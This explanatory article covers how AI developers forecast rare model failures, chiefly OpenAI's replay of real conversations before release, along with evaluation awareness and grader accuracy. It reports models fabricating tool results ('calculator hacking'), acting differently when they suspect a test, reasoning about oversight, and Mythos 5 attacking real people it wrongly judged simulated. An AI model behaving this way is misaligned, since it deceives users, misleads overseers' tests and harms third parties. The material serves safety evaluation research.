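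The first 1,000 prompts have a 61% chance of containing no trigger. If they contain none, the method keeps the prompts with somewhat long responses and changes those, which is unlikely to create the trigger. It will then probably report about 0.01%, one-sixth of the true value. Adding more levels won't help, but starting again with new prompts will, since five separate runs have only an 8% chance of all missing the trigger in their first sets.

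The other methods can miss failures for different reasons:

| Method | What stays fixed | What varies | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over responses (Angell and colleagues) | Prompt | Response | Model weights | Harmful responses that the proposal rarely gives |
| Rare event analysis (Dorman and colleagues) | Prompt | Response | Responses, and new endings for partial ones | Responses that the step-by-step changes don't reach |
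| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Rule for choosing the output | Prompt | Model weights | Prompts that the search doesn't reach |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Rule for choosing the output | Prompt | Internal activity | Failures from parts that the method wrongly treats as independent |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Rule for choosing the output | Prompt | Responses only | Failures with no milder version nearby |

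(In the tests of Claude and GPT-5.4, the responses were random too, so those estimates cover both prompts and responses.)

The first two methods estimate the failure probability of one prompt, while the other three estimate the share of prompts that cause a failure. To estimate the risk over both prompts and responses, a tester can draw prompts at random and use importance sampling on each. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, this takes a million responses, compared with ten million for ordinary sampling at 10,000 responses per prompt. Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed per prompt, but it won't reveal a rare trigger that is missing from the 1,000 prompts.

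Activation extrapolation is the only one of these methods that could detect such a trigger without first producing the failure, but its published tests cover only single tokens in models with at most four layers. A low estimate from any of these methods therefore doesn't rule out a hidden trigger in a large model.

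## Replaying real conversations before release, 2026

Testers usually write, generate or select their own prompts, so the failure rate on those prompts may not match the rate users will see. A developer with a model already in use can take prompts from real conversations instead. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method for this called *deployment simulation*. The company replays recent conversations through an unreleased model, counts the bad responses and uses the result to forecast how the model will behave once released. The input distribution is then whatever users sent recently, so testers don't have to choose a mix of prompts, which could by itself determine which model looks safer.

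### Five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model, called the candidate, write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
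4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and count the share of responses it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user planned a trip with the old model over three messages and then asked for the total cost. The replay keeps the conversation through that question, and the candidate model answers it.

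The candidate model writes only one response to each message. This is efficient for estimating a mean, but it can't show whether a few prompts account for most of the risk. The method also doesn't capture how the user would have reacted to the new response. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### Twelve of 13 directions

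The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The rates therefore describe only part of the real traffic.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and made similar forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

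The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release, the team improved the replay software and registered new forecasts, a day before any member looked at the outcomes.

The baseline for comparison was OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, which gives 27 rates over three launches. Of these, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and *Challenging Prompts* correctly predicted seven (54%).

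In five of the 13 cases, the replay predicted correctly and the hard prompts didn't. The reverse never happened. But three of those five concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the result was a tie, which counted as a wrong prediction. The hard prompts predicted the wrong direction only in the other two. The replay predicted well, but 13 cases are too few to say how much better it is than the hard prompts.

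### Little gain over last time's rates

The predicted rates were also fairly close to the observed ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

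A similarly high correlation can be achieved without the replay, because some kinds of misbehavior are 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a prediction that GPT-5.2's rates won't change.

| Flagged responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
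|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and it didn't. To score a forecast *p* when the grader flags *K* of *N* responses, they used

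−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*))/*N*

where lower is better. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it won on eight of 11 kinds, and elsewhere on only three of nine. The old rate is naturally hard to beat when little has changed.

The average also depends on a few common behaviors, because this score penalizes errors partly in proportion to how often the behavior occurs. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of 2.5, which added more to the penalty than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but its deficit would have more than doubled if the excluded behavior were lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would triple. So the overall result is weak evidence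 for or against the replay.

The replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts did, and was more accurate for six of nine kinds (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected errors in both comparisons after seeing the outcomes. On the forecasts from March, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

### 1.7 predicted, 35.2 observed

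The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses to 1.7, but the observed rate was 35.2.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users start sending different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If *R*₅.₂ and *R*₅.₄ are the rates when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4, then

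*R*₅.₂/observed = (*R*₅.₂/*R*₅.₄) × (*R*₅.₄/observed)

The first factor on the right comes from the choice of conversations, and the second comes from the replay environment. The two can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right despite both errors, as when the older conversations double the measured rate and the environment halves it.

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so flaws in the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service. They say they have since fixed this, but they haven't published a new blind forecast that would show how much the fix helps.

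The choice of conversations mattered less, but this could change. The replay covered successive versions of one product over a few months, and a model with new abilities could attract different requests. Misbehavior rates also drifted from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the drift. Williams and colleagues therefore think the most recent conversations would be a better source than conversations from the long periods they used.

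The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has been shown to work on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues showed after the model's release that the automated search would have caught it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A behavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out new behaviors at least that common, provided that the search finds everything that appears ten times or more and that there are at most ten new kinds.

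### Replacing the tools

Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' output. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

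At first, a judge model that compared a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

A judge can mistake replayed sessions for real ones even when their failure rate is wrong, so comparing the rates gives stronger evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, OpenAI found that the rates of misbehavior matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

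### Conversations that anyone can use

Because outside testers can't see a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

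*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between misbehavior rates on WildChat and in real use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

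Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from an honest mistake. Without it, the average error on the deceptive behaviors in the main study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Public conversations are thus good enough to roughly estimate common failures in chat, but not in agents.

### Does the model think it's a test?

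*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can lead the model to behave better than it would with real users, or just differently, so a failure rate can be misleading even if the prompts cover the right topics in the right proportions.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judge whether it came from a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. Another monitor searched for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the scenario.

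| | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations were much closer to the real ones. The copy judged 5.1% of them to be tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. It recognized most of the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

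This comparison was easy for the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues conversations that another model began, which it might detect as unusual. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because it predicted that the model's reasoning would mention an evaluation in 2.7 per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 2.2 per 100,000.

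Models may also rarely suspect a test because the replay leaves something out. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models think they are being tested. A replay that doesn't reproduce them gives the model less reason to be suspicious, but is also less realistic.

It is harder to tell how much a suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior. Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, examined the model's internal activity, and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The company's report gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes this omission.

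A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond a cybersecurity exercise, and its targets were real people. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

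### A hundred false flags for ten failures

The rates in the replay study count every response the graders flagged, including any false alarms. If 10 of 100,000 responses are real failures, a grader that catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless responses will flag about 110, of which about 100 are false alarms.

A grader with many false alarms makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, and a check after release won't reveal this because it uses the same grader. If the grader raises about 100 false alarms per 100,000, and the forecast is 10 real failures but the true number turns out to be 30, the graded counts are about 110 before release and 130 afterward. The forecast seems to be off by a factor of 1.2 when it was off by a factor of three.

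For 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, the graders flagged fewer than 100 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so their false-alarm rates for those kinds must have been below 0.1%. But even a much lower false-alarm rate can matter when the misbehavior is rare. The grader for extremism flagged 4.6 responses per 100,000, and all of those flags could be false if it wrongly flagged about one harmless response in 22,000.

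At 4.6 flags per 100,000 conversations, there would be only about 32 in 700,000, few enough for people to check by hand. OpenAI had people review the metagaming flags in an earlier sample of ChatGPT responses, and they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of responses. The automated monitor in the replay study gave a rate of 0.12% for GPT-5.2, but the two samples came from different models, so the gap isn't necessarily due to false alarms.

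Missed failures are harder to count because they could be anywhere among the unflagged responses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many cases a cheating monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already identified, and treated its results as lower bounds. This check covers only the kinds of cheating that people noticed. Several of OpenAI's deception graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of unreleased models, several properties that make monitoring possible appear to be weakening.

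### Ordinary traffic and hard prompts

Results on hard prompts can poorly predict how often users will see a failure, because a new model can stop failing on the prompts that older models failed on and still fail on others that users send. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, whereas GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of them. From this result, Williams and colleagues' formula for converting hard-prompt scores into real rates predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses. The replay predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

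The formula was not a strong baseline, however, because it fitted a two-parameter line to the results of only three earlier models. Testers also use hard prompts mainly to see what a model does in severe situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic, rather than to forecast rates.

Replay can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does for rare responses. OpenAI has also introduced LASER, a method it says uses classifiers and reasoning models to find the most valuable data for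 safety evaluation. Neither approach helps with a failure that depends on a new ability, since nobody could have used that ability in the older conversations.

Real and invented prompts may agree more than expected when they are used to compare models rather than forecast rates. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models from several companies by how often each misbehaved on WildChat prompts, and compared this with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations meant to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary prompts may reveal something about how a model behaves in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and only the first would justify using ordinary traffic to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

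OpenAI has kept both methods. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results on Challenging Prompts and a forecast from replayed Codex sessions.
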